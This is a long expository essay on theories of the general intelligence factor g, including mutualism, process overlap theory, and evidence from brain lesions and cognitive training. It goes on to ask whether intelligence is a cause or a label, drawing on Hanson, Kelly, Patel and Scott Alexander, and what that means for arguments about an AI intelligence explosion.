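Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, looked for this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the same two tests again about a year and a half later. They compared three models of how the scores changed. In one, a growing *g* raised both scores, and in another, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse. The mutualism model, in which each helped the other, fitted far better than the other two, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

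Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, followed 227 children aged 6 to 8. As the team expected, the effects were stronger than in older children. The standardised effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second, compared with 0.20 in the older group. They also checked whether their method was biased towards mutualism. When they simulated data from a *g* model, the method correctly selected that model in 999 of 1,000 cases.

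*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) argues that the 2017 result is probably due to regression to the mean. In its example, a professional darts player usually scores 26 and a beginner 16, but today both score 15. The professional will probably improve much more in the next round, though neither has learned anything. Similarly, if two teenagers have the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, she is more likely to have scored below her usual level, because people with large vocabularies tend to reason well. Her next score will therefore tend to rise more, which will make it look as if her vocabulary had helped.

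When Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data without adjusting for the starting score in reasoning, the effect of vocabulary fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the analysis backwards in time. A real effect should have changed sign, but the estimates stayed slightly positive.

Dropping the adjustment can also bias the result. In the mutualism model, growth slows as a skill nears its limit. Teenagers with large vocabularies tend to reason well already and may have less left to gain, which could hide any effect of vocabulary on reasoning. The 2017 data are compatible with mutualism, but they support it much less strongly than the model comparison suggested.

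The same argument has continued this year. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, didn't have the children's scores, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the type of model Ren and colleagues used showed a positive effect on later scores, and only the effect of associative learning on fluid intelligence was statistically significant. A model with no direct effects between the two abilities also fitted very well.

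### The same correlations from different causes

Three different mechanisms could make four tests all correlate with one another at exactly 0.40. A common cause produces this pattern if every test has a loading of 0.63 on it. Sampling produces it if every test draws on 400 of 1,000 independent elements and every pair shares 160. Mutualism produces it if the four skills have independent, equally variable limits and a coupling of about 0.136 between each pair. A factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it gives the same result in all three cases, and testing more people would not show which mechanism is at work.

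Correlations can still rule out particular versions of a theory. Van der Maas and colleagues mention a version in which the skills help each other in a circle, which doesn't match any factor model. Shalizi wonders in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) whether the geometry of people's scores could separate sampling from a factor model. If a few factors determine everyone's expected scores, those scores must lie on a flat surface with few dimensions, but a large pool of abilities imposes no such limit. He isn't sure this would work. Real scores also reflect luck and abilities specific to each test, which would scatter the scores off the surface under either theory.

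The theories do differ in what they predict when someone changes an ability:

| | After training one ability | After damage to one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Other abilities improve only if the training improves the common cause | Other abilities suffer only if the damage reaches the common cause |
| Sampling | Other abilities improve if they use the trained elements | Other abilities suffer if they use the lost elements |
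| Mutualism | Other abilities improve gradually, especially in childhood | Other abilities may decline later or, in a child, grow less |

If training equally improved all 400 elements used in one of the four tests, each of the other tests would gain 40% as much, because each uses 160 of those elements. Under mutualism, raising the limit on one skill would eventually give each of the others a little under a fifth of the trained skill's gain. With a common cause, all four scores would rise equally if training raised the cause itself, but the other three wouldn't change if training taught only tricks for one test.

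Training studies can look for these patterns, but a failure to find gains on other tests would be weak evidence against any of these explanations. The training might have missed the common cause, improved elements that few other tests use, or raised a skill temporarily without raising its limit. In the last case, the mutualism equation predicts that the skill will gradually decline again.

Van der Maas and colleagues argue that mutualism can explain why brain damage sometimes impairs only specific skills. Skills that helped each other grow during childhood may work separately in an adult, so losing one needn't impair the rest. Taken literally, however, their equation implies that skills support each other for life. In the two-skill example, if a person lost the first skill completely, the second would fall from 3.75 to 3, the limit it would have reached alone. The model avoids that prediction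 only if the couplings fade once the skills have grown.

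## The bottleneck view of g

In Thomson's sampling theory, a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses, so someone who lacks a few elements can make up for them with others. On the bottleneck view, this often isn't possible. A restaurant with an excellent kitchen and too few waiters will serve cold food, and hiring a better cook won't help. The psychologist Nelson Cowan uses much the same comparison to explain process overlap theory, the most detailed version of this view.

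In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kovacs and Conway distinguish two kinds of mental process. Specific processes help with one kind of test. For example, picturing a rotated shape helps with spatial tests. Executive processes control how a person works on nearly every kind of test. They include keeping a goal in mind, switching between rules, ignoring distractions and holding back a tempting wrong answer.

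Kovacs and Conway give the example of the series 2, 4, 8, where the possible next numbers are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once, because each number is double the one before. Since 16 isn't on the list, they have to drop that rule and find another. The gaps so far are 2 and 4, so the next gap could be 6, which gives 14. The hard part is dropping the doubling rule, since the arithmetic is trivial. They think that picture puzzles require the same self-control, and that this is why scores on number series and picture puzzles correlate strongly.

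### The response formula

Their formula gives the chance that a person answers a test item correctly:

P(correct) = Π [e^S ÷ (1 + e^S)], where S = Σ a(θ − b)

θ is the person's score on one process, b is how difficult the item is in that domain (executive, verbal, spatial and so on), and a is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. The Σ adds the processes within a domain to give S. The fraction turns S into a chance between 0 and 1, so an S of 0 gives 0.5 and an S of 2.2 gives 0.9. The Π multiplies the chances for all the domains that the item uses.

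Within a domain, strength in one process makes up for weakness in another. Suppose an item uses two executive processes, with a = 1 and b = 0. Someone who scores 1 for ignoring distractions and −1 for switching rules has the same S, 0, as someone who scores 0 for both, so each has a 0.5 chance of coping with the executive part.

The chances of success multiply across domains, so a strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another. If a person has a 0.5 chance of succeeding on the executive part and a 0.9 chance on the specific part, the overall chance is 0.45.

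| | Executive part | Specific part | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| After perfecting the specific part | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| After improving the executive part instead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

If the formula added up all the processes, this person's S would be 0 + 2.2, and the chance of success would be 0.9 from the start. The strong specific ability would hide the executive weakness.

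The formula treats all domains alike, so if we swapped the starting values, the specific part would be the bottleneck for that item. Executive processes have a special role only because so many tests use them. For example, a poor sense of direction lowers scores on spatial tests, but poor attention lowers scores on almost every test.

### A general factor without causal g

Suppose there are three unrelated executive processes, A, B and C. A vocabulary test uses A and B, an arithmetic test uses B and C, and a puzzle test uses A and C. Each pair of tests has one process in common, so all the scores correlate positively and yield a general factor. But no process contributes to all three tests, so nothing in the mind corresponds to that factor.

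In a conference abstract, Kovacs and Conway report the same result from simulations based on their theory. They gave their simulated people no general ability, and a model with *g* at the top still fitted the scores.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat *g* as an index, like a rating of someone's general health. They argue that a general factor gives only an "illusion of explanation", but they regard specific abilities, such as verbal ability, as real causes of test scores.

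This argument needs several executive processes, because a single limited process that every test relied on would be causal *g*. Kovacs and Conway point out that tests of executive control often correlate only weakly, which suggests that there is no single controller. In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), a commentary published with Kovacs and Conway's paper, Deary, Cox and Ritchie prefer an older theory in which a basic mechanism limits all thinking. They think this mechanism could be the general efficiency of the brain, and compare it to a cassette player that spoils every tape if it is damaged. The title of another commentary, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), makes a similar claim. A bottleneck is therefore compatible with causal *g*, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether there is one bottleneck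 or several.

### Working memory and fluid intelligence

Working memory keeps information available while a person uses it or deals with distractions. In a reading span test, people read several sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. In a simple span test, they only have to remember a list of words. Both tests involve storing words, but the reading span test also requires people to control their attention.

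Kovacs and Conway argue that this extra demand makes working memory more general. Verbal and spatial versions of the demanding tests correlate with each other about as strongly as simple tests of the same kind do. The correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence was 0.72 in one meta-analysis and 0.85 in another. Fluid intelligence is almost indistinguishable from *g* in factor analyses, with correlations of 0.93 or more.

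The theory explains both links. Tests of fluid intelligence require little knowledge, so they mostly measure executive processes. When psychologists calculate *g* from a varied set of tests, the specific abilities largely cancel out, and executive processes account for most of what is left.

An experiment by the neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues shows how an executive failure can keep people from using a specific ability they have. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one stream. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should now watch the right-hand stream, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. They performed normally once the experimenters pointed out their mistakes. This lapse, called goal neglect, was almost universal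 among people more than one standard deviation below average in fluid intelligence and very rare among people above average.

### Stronger correlations among low scorers

Spearman noticed that mental tests tend to correlate more strongly among people with low scores. This seems odd if *g* makes people clever, because *g* accounts for more of the variance among people who have less of it. The pattern can be explained if the factors behind test performance multiply together.

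Suppose that people in a low-scoring group have a chance of either 0.4 or 0.6 of passing the executive part of each item, while people in a high-scoring group have a chance of 0.8 or 1. In both groups, the chance of passing the specific part is 0.7 or 0.9, independently for each of two tests, and all these values are equally common. If the tests are long enough for luck to even out, their scores correlate at 0.71 in the low group and 0.44 in the high group. Raising the chance on the specific part from 0.7 to 0.9 adds an average of 0.18 to the score in the high group but only 0.10 in the low group, where failures on the executive part cancel more of the gain. Differences in the specific parts therefore make a person's two scores differ less in the low group.

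Detterman, Petersen and Frey, in *Process Overlap and System Theory* (2016), found the same pattern with a stricter rule, under which the weakest process alone determines the score. They simulated 2,500 people, each with nine unrelated processes. Every test used the same three central processes, plus one of three input processes and one of three output processes. The nine possible tests correlated at 0.65 on average. When the researchers split the people at the median, the average was 0.51 in the lower half and 0.27 in the upper half. Both are below 0.65 because each half covers a narrower range of scores. With one central process instead of three, the average correlation for the whole group fell to 0.44.

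They then gave half of the simulated people a severe weakness in one central process, and the other half an equally severe weakness in another. The nine test scores predicted which weakness a person had no better than a coin toss, although the values of the underlying processes identified it in over 90% of cases. If real minds work like this, a low IQ score may give little information about which process is limiting someone's performance.

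Evidence from real tests is mixed. Kovacs and Conway note that correlations between tests have weakened as average scores have risen over the generations, which is what we would expect if the executive bottleneck had become less severe. But *Bridge Over Troubled Water* (Colom, Chuderski and Santarnecchi, 2016) cites a study of 4,253 people that found a large difference between low and high scorers on tests of acquired knowledge and only a very small one on tests of fluid intelligence. This doesn't fit the theory well, because fluid tests are supposed to make the heaviest demands on executive processes and so should show the larger difference. Colom and colleagues suggest that differences in education may explain the pattern instead.

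### Objections to the theory

Colom and colleagues also doubt that attention control is the bottleneck. In a study they cite, fluid intelligence correlated at only 0.39 with the ability to suppress unwanted responses, but at 1.0 with short-term storage, after correction for measurement error. In another study, attention control had no relation to fluid intelligence once the researchers accounted for storage. Colom and colleagues add that simple span tests, when scored properly, predict fluid intelligence as well as the demanding ones. They conclude that people differ mainly in how many items, or links between items, they can hold in mind at once.

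If they are right, Kovacs and Conway have named the wrong bottleneck, but there could still be another. Someone who can keep only two rules in mind will fail a puzzle that needs three, whatever their other strengths.

Their point about goal neglect is harder to answer. If people who score above average hardly ever forget the goal, forgetting it can't explain why some of them score much higher than others. Other executive processes might still vary among these people, but then the most vivid evidence for the theory applies only to the lower half of the population.

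In *Process Overlap and g Do Not Adequately Account for a General Factor of Intelligence* (2016), Ackerman objects that the theory covers too little of what people mean by intelligence. It leaves out education, although children who miss school do much worse on tests of *g*. He also cites a test of verbal fluency and memory that correlated at 0.62 with a measure of general ability, slightly higher than the 0.58 for Raven's matrices, but at only 0.39 with a set of working memory tests.

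Vocabulary tests also pose a problem for the bottleneck view. An adult needs little attention control to say what "reluctant" means, yet all three vocabulary tests in the study by Johnson and colleagues had higher loadings on *g* than Raven's matrices did. Executive limits may have mattered earlier, when people were learning the words. If so, part of the positive manifold comes from childhood development rather than from what happens during the test, which makes the theory more like mutualism. Kovacs and Conway allow for this and list mutualism as a likely second source of the correlations.

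Deary, Cox and Ritchie tested two of the theory's claims on a group of Scots born in 1936. If executive processes depend heavily on the frontal lobes, mental tests should correlate more strongly among people whose frontal lobes have shrunk. Among 681 people aged about 73, a common factor accounted for 53% of the variance in test scores at the highest level of shrinkage and 29% at the lowest. The difference was in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant because the estimates were so imprecise.

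They also tested the claim that fluid intelligence has a consistent location in the brain but *g* does not. They calculated *g* from one set of tests and fluid intelligence from another. The two measures correlated almost equally with the size of each frontal and parietal region, so these data give no reason to separate *g* from fluid intelligence.

Other psychologists have been more enthusiastic. Schneider and McGrew (2019) titled their paper *Process Overlap Theory is a Milestone Achievement Among Intelligence Theories*.

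### What brain injuries show

Brain injuries can sometimes show what happens when a suspected bottleneck is damaged, which correlations can't. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) worked out what rival models of intelligence predict when an injury impairs one ability. They compared these predictions with evidence about focal lesions of the cortex (injuries confined to a small area of the brain's outer layer).

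They concluded that such lesions cause local deficits and do not impair all abilities. On this evidence, no small area of the cortex is a bottleneck for all thinking. They rejected several kinds of model, including mutualism and "process sampling" models, a label that fits process overlap theory. The evidence was compatible with models in which *g* and the specific abilities influence each test separately, since an injury could then damage a specific ability and leave *g* intact. It was also compatible with one version of Thomson's theory, in which a small lesion presumably destroys too few bonds to affect other abilities much.

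Kovacs and Conway can accept much of this. They expect damage to a language area to impair mainly verbal tests, and they cite such cases as evidence against a single general ability. The crucial cases are injuries to the regions that support executive processes, because on their view these injuries should lower scores on many kinds of test.

*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) reports that, among 80 patients, damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not. Kovacs and Conway report that damage to these regions lowers IQ by 6.5 points, compared with one point for the same amount of damage elsewhere. They note that frontal injuries often leave acquired knowledge intact. These losses are therefore broader than a problem with language or spatial skill, but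 they don't affect every ability.

A larger study comes closer to finding a bottleneck. In *Multivariate lesion-behavior mapping of general cognitive ability and its psychometric constituents*, Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues (2020) analysed 402 patients with focal lesions. They found that *g* was statistically the same as working memory, and that both depended on a place where several tracts of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, meet. They checked the result in another 101 stroke patients and found a correlation of 0.42. That would account for about 18% of the variance, so most of the differences between patients must have had other causes.

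This doesn't directly contradict Protzko and Colom, who considered lesions of the cortex. Damage to a junction in the brain's wiring could affect many abilities even if damage to any one patch of cortex doesn't. Their standard is also demanding, because a theory with several executive processes in different places doesn't predict that one small injury will impair everything. A general influence also need not have a location. If *g* reflects the health of the whole brain, a small injury would barely change it. The lesion evidence therefore counts against a single bottleneck in one part of the cortex, but it is much weaker evidence against a network of several bottlenecks.

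In a forum post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used the paper to explain why exercises that improve working memory have not made people generally more intelligent. He argued that if damage to working memory doesn't lower *g*, training working memory can't raise it. His premise fits poorly with the results of Bowren and colleagues. But if working memory is a bottleneck, training that widened it should help with nearly everything, so defenders of the bottleneck view have to say that the exercises taught only tricks for particular memory tasks.

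### What a machine need not share

If the bottleneck view is right, *g* reflects a limit of human brains. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and their attention wanders. A machine could have a far larger working memory and never lose track of an instruction. The reason human abilities tend to correlate would not apply to it, so its skill at one task might be a weak predictor of its skill at another.

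A puzzle described by Kovacs and Conway helps explain why. People work out the size and colour of a missing figure. This requires colour vision, but colour vision contributes nothing to differences in scores when everyone taking the test sees colours well. Completely colour-blind people who worked out the rest would have to guess between three answers, giving them a one-in-three chance of success. In a group with partly impaired colour vision, small differences in that impairment could greatly affect scores.

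The bottleneck therefore depends on the test-taker as well as the task. Machines might need executive control for nearly every task but have so much of it that it explains no differences between them, as is the case with colour vision in most people.

This inference would also hold if the human bottleneck were short-term storage or the general health of the brain rather than executive control, since a machine need not share those limits either. It would fail if tests correlate because the tasks themselves have steps in common. For instance, any person or machine that can't read will do badly at every written test. A group of machines could also share a limit of their own, which human test scores couldn't reveal.

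The bottleneck view has two opposite implications for arguments about AI risk. Human test scores would give no reason to expect that a machine that excels at some tasks will excel at the rest. But a machine without the human limit could have a large advantage on many tasks at once. In the earlier example, removing the executive limit entirely would double the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.90, as it would for every other task with the same starting values. Any further gains would have to come from improving the specific abilities.

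## Whether intelligence is a cause or only a name for results

Kovacs and Conway kept *g* as an index and rejected it as a cause of test scores. Some critics of AI risk arguments would treat the everyday word "intelligence" the same way. In a play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to send people to sleep. The critics see the same mistake in this chain of reasoning:

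1. Some people, animals and machines succeed at many tasks.
2. We add up these successes and call the total intelligence.
3. We explain the successes by saying that the agent is intelligent.
4. We conclude that an agent with far more intelligence would succeed at far more tasks, including some that nobody has managed yet.

Step 3 only repeats step 2. Step 4 then treats the total as an ingredient that a machine could have more of.

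A football club's points are a total of this kind. A club with 60 points will usually beat one with 20, so the total is a good predictor. But having more points doesn't cause a club to win. To win more, it has to find a better striker or defend corners properly, and progress on one does little for the other. If intelligence is like this, we can still use it to predict who will do well at a new task, but a machine could become more intelligent only by improving its abilities one at a time.

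### Hanson's theory of betterness

Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to dividing bits by resources, turned the critique into a parody in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better and uses it to improve his health, his wealth, his work habits and the theory itself. After a few rounds he can build a better business or army, and soon he rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because making a better cup of tea has almost nothing to do with making a better bridge.

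Hanson thought a general theory of intelligence would be much like a general theory of betterness, since "intelligence" just means ability at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He allowed that such theories could exist but expected them to add little power. He expected machines to eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task, but doubted that one machine would get there alone within weeks.

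The parody works only if mental tasks are about as unlike one another as tea and bridges, and they may not be. Planning a route and checking a proof both involve keeping a goal in mind and noticing mistakes. People who are good at one mental task also tend to be good at others.

Hanson soon made the case again without the parody in *Debating Yudkowsky*, where he asked how many powerful insights into thinking in general, rather than about particular topics, remain undiscovered. Yudkowsky had cited the common factor in IQ scores as one reason to think some do. Hanson offered three other explanations of that factor. Abilities may strengthen one another, as in mutualism. People who are good with words may tend to have children with people who are good with numbers, so their children inherit both strengths. Or brains may differ in some chemical resource that all thinking uses.

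Hanson denied that clever people have some feature of brain design that other people lack. But a shared chemical resource would still be a single cause of success at many tasks, so he wasn't claiming that intelligence can only be a label. In a machine, the equivalent of that chemical might be extra processing power, which rival teams could also buy. He expected future superintelligences to owe their breadth mainly to computing power and a vast stock of knowledge, because in other fields most of the value of innovation has come from many small improvements.

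Hanson later gave an everyday example in an interview that Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He said that any ordinary company is "a superintelligence of sorts", since it can do far more than any individual and is always trying to improve itself, yet companies improve slowly. (Bostrom had excluded companies because they aren't intellects.) Hanson added that a fund can't beat the market by picking the smartest companies, because investors already put their money wherever it earns most. This argument about investors is weaker, because it concerns the value of slightly more intelligence at today's prices, not what would happen if a huge amount of it became cheap.

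### Kelly's animals and *g* in AI research

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made five claims in an essay that The New Atlantis quotes with approval:

- Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
- People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
- Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
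- The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
- Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

He supported the first claim by arguing that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and that there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. The New Atlantis adds that dogs read people's faces and voices in ways chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways dogs can't.

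Kelly is probably right about the animals, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A machine that beat people on every dimension would be smarter than humans in the clear sense that Good used. The lack of an order also doesn't show that there is no common cause. Nobody can rank a van, a bus and a sports car from worst to best, yet a more powerful engine would make any of them faster, better on hills and able to pull a heavier load.

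AI research had little commitment to *g*, though The New Atlantis also expected it to suffer from one. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) reports that most AI architectures of the time did not assume that human-level intelligence needs a single mechanism. The paper's own warning was for projects that try to copy how the human mind works.

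Serpico and Frixione distinguish AI projects that copy the workings of the mind from ones that copy only what people can do. They think *g* as a statistic may be useful for the second kind, because IQ tests could help measure a machine's performance. The first kind would need *g* to be a cause, and many neuroscientists doubt that such a cause exists. An engineer who adds an all-purpose module on the assumption that people have *g* may be copying something that people don't have. One of their examples is a design by the AI researcher Pei Wang, in which one general component runs many specialised programs.

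The warning is sensible for anyone copying the brain, but it has little bearing on what a machine could be like, since engineers built wheels even though animals have none. The suggestion about IQ tests is more doubtful because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel pointed out, a test that reflects broad ability in people may not do so in a machine with a different design.

### Patel on intelligence and power

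One way to escape the circle is to stop looking for a cause and define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes trying this definition in a conversation. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three competent and clever, but he saw that he had defined intelligence as power. He writes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

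A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, has the opposite problem, because the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to this skill than to height.

The formal definitions don't quite lead to the result Patel fears. Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent across the same environments, and Yudkowsky's bits depend on what would have happened without the agent. To score Stalin fairly, we would have to ask how another person would have done in his office, with the same party and police, and how Stalin would have done as a shipping clerk. Much of his power would then count as part of his surroundings. But outside a formula it is hard to separate the person from the position, and people who talk casually about "achieving goals" usually don't try to.

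Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get many people to work together, and that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, who helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a country's success. The correlation between IQ and national success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because rich countries also have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

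A commenter on Patel's essay accepted much of this but drew a more worrying conclusion. A physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill usually belong to different people, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI could have both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals together. On this view, the office Stalin held matters less than how well a group can plan and act as one.

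The reply makes good use of Patel's own point about groups, but it also assumes that the copies would cooperate better than people do and that someone would give them the chance to act in the physical world. Neither assumption follows from a high score on any intelligence test, though the commenter states the second one openly.

### The comparison with strength

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, thinks both sides of the dispute expect too much of an ordinary word. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he answers the charge that belief in an intelligence explosion requires Platonism, here meaning the view that intelligence exists as a pure essence. He writes that all concepts are "bundles of useful correlations".

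Alexander uses strength as an example. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. We don't need to list these claims separately because they are nearly always true or false together. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. If grip, arm strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated, we should stop using the word "strength".

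Alexander compares two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of people's stronger and weaker hands correlate at 0.76. A straight-line prediction from one SAT score would therefore account for 52% of the variance in the other, compared with 58% for the two hands.

These figures support calling intelligence a useful concept, but the SAT is a favourable example because both parts are timed tests that people read and answer at a desk, after years of the same schooling. Across the 62 more varied tasks that Erceg and colleagues used, the average correlation was 0.41, which corresponds to only 17% of the variance. Alexander acknowledges that different abilities are only loosely related. He mentions that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, and says we can be surprised either that the world's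 best chess player scored no higher or that someone selected only for chess scored in the top 1%.

One rejoinder used the example of a "football quotient", an average of dribbling, shooting and the other skills of the game. It would be useful and might predict who plays basketball well, but a goalkeeper and a striker could have the same score. If the test had a written part on the rules and a physical part on the pitch, people's scores on the two would probably correlate, because those who play also learn the rules. A language model could do brilliantly on the written part but be unable to attempt the physical one, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. The correlation among people depends on how they live and on what they all have, such as eyes, legs and long-term memory.

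Alexander claims only that the bundled abilities occur together in the cases we know, so the rejoinder doesn't refute him. But it does limit what we can infer about a new kind of mind. He answers that larger networks with more training data have improved at many tasks together, which is a claim about AI models and needs its own evidence.

Alexander then argues that a bundle is enough for an explosion. Suppose someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. We can call this a "strength explosion" without believing in any essence of strength.

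The example depends on the box holding steroids, which make muscles grow all over the body. A booklet of forearm exercises would have improved grip and not much else. So besides correlation, there must be something that an agent can obtain with one ability and that improves many. Alexander's real candidate is chip design, since a machine that designs better chips could run larger networks, which might then do better at everything.

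### Changing one thing at a time

This suggests that we can tell a cause from a label by changing one thing and seeing how many abilities change with it. By this test, strength counts as a cause when the change is taking steroids, but mostly not when it is doing bicep curls, so we have to apply the test separately to each kind of change.

With mental tests, the loadings make the prediction fairly exact. In the earlier example, vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on *g*. If something raises only *g*, by half a standard deviation, the four scores should rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. If vocabulary and arithmetic rise by those amounts while puzzles and memory stay the same, the change has affected specific skills, even though the average score is higher.

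Some changes affect many abilities. Alexander mentions lead, poor childhood nutrition and dementia, and says iodine supplements have raised IQ by a few points across whole populations. Each of these might still act on many separate parts of the brain, as good childhoods do in Shalizi's argument, so a broad effect doesn't prove that the abilities share a mechanism. An intelligence explosion may not require a shared mechanism, though. If a machine can make or buy one thing that improves all its abilities, it can become more capable all round, even if that thing acts on each ability separately.

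Working memory training is a more specific change, and its results have been disappointing. Psychologists call it near transfer when practice improves similar tasks and far transfer when it improves very different ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. People got better at other memory tasks soon after training. But compared with control groups that had also done some activity, and so had similar reasons to expect improvement, they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

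*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and added training with music, chess and video games. The average far transfer was zero after adjustment for placebo effects and publication bias. Some individual studies have found a positive effect, and *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) cites some evidence that increasing working memory also increases fluid intelligence, but the pooled results should carry more weight.

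The psychologist Richard Haier similarly says in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that *g* is very hard to change with training, drugs or anything else. This is compatible with both views, since a defender of causal *g* can say that the cause lies deep in the brain's biology, and a critic can say that there is no such cause to change. But the training results do show that none of these exercises works like the steroids in Alexander's box.

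School provides much more training. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. But an IQ score averages several tests, so the rise could come from *g* or from particular skills.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to separate these in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. After allowing for the score at 11, they compared three models, in which education was linked to the later scores only through *g*, only through direct links to particular tests, or through both. The model with only direct links fitted best.

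This suggests that school works more like a varied programme of exercises than like steroids. The study wasn't an experiment, though, so those who stayed at school longer may have differed from the others in ways that one test at 11 didn't capture. Even if education doesn't raise a common cause, something else might.

Curry argues that even if researchers did find such a cause, and it was working memory, we still shouldn't say that working memory is intelligence. Working memory correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with fluid intelligence but at only 0.3 to 0.6 with *g* as a whole, which also reflects what people know. And *g* only compares people, whereas we can measure one person's working memory without testing anyone else. Curry sees *g* mainly as something to be explained, though he thinks it remains useful for connecting the everyday idea of being smart with the workings of the brain.

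His argument shows that a person's rank isn't a property of that person, but such a property could still help cause the rank. A girl's place when her class lines up by height isn't a property of her bones, but if her bones grow and nobody else's do, she will move along the line.

### One mechanism or many

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, sets out two hypotheses about how general intelligence works. The compact hypothesis is that a single method can solve most real-world problems efficiently. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general mind combines many narrow methods, each good for one kind of problem.

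The difference affects how fast a mind could improve. With one method, getting better at predicting the weather might also help with predicting prices or elections, whereas with many, each field needs its own work, which soon brings smaller gains. According to the essay, progress towards superhuman intelligence is therefore likely to be much slower if the ensemble hypothesis is true.

A commenter distinguished three kinds of mind. The first has one general method that works on every problem. The second has a set of narrow methods and can solve only the problems those methods were made for. The third starts with few methods but can make a new narrow one for almost any problem when it needs to. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe the third kind.

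The three possibilities lead to different predictions:

| | Master key | Ring of keys | Key-cutting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long practice at one task | Unrelated tasks improve | Unrelated tasks don't improve | Unrelated tasks mostly don't improve |
| An unfamiliar kind of task | Good from the start | Poor, and stays poor | Poor at first, then improves |
| A better shared process | Every ability improves | There is no shared process | New skills come faster, old ones change little |

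The training studies are evidence against the view that people have one general method for every problem. They aren't decisive, because even a mind with such a method would need to learn particular facts, and knowing chess openings is no help at Go. The view that people have a separate built-in method for each kind of problem also has difficulties, because people learn to read, type and play the piano, and evolution can't have supplied ready-made methods for those.

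Evidence from the brain supports the same conclusion. Some people with damage to one region can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a few have the opposite problem, which suggests that even vision uses separate methods. But experience shapes those methods. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, and by nine months they are better with human faces. In people born blind, the region that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. The essay treats the narrowing in babies as strong evidence against fully general perception, but we would also expect it from a general process that builds specialised skills from experience.

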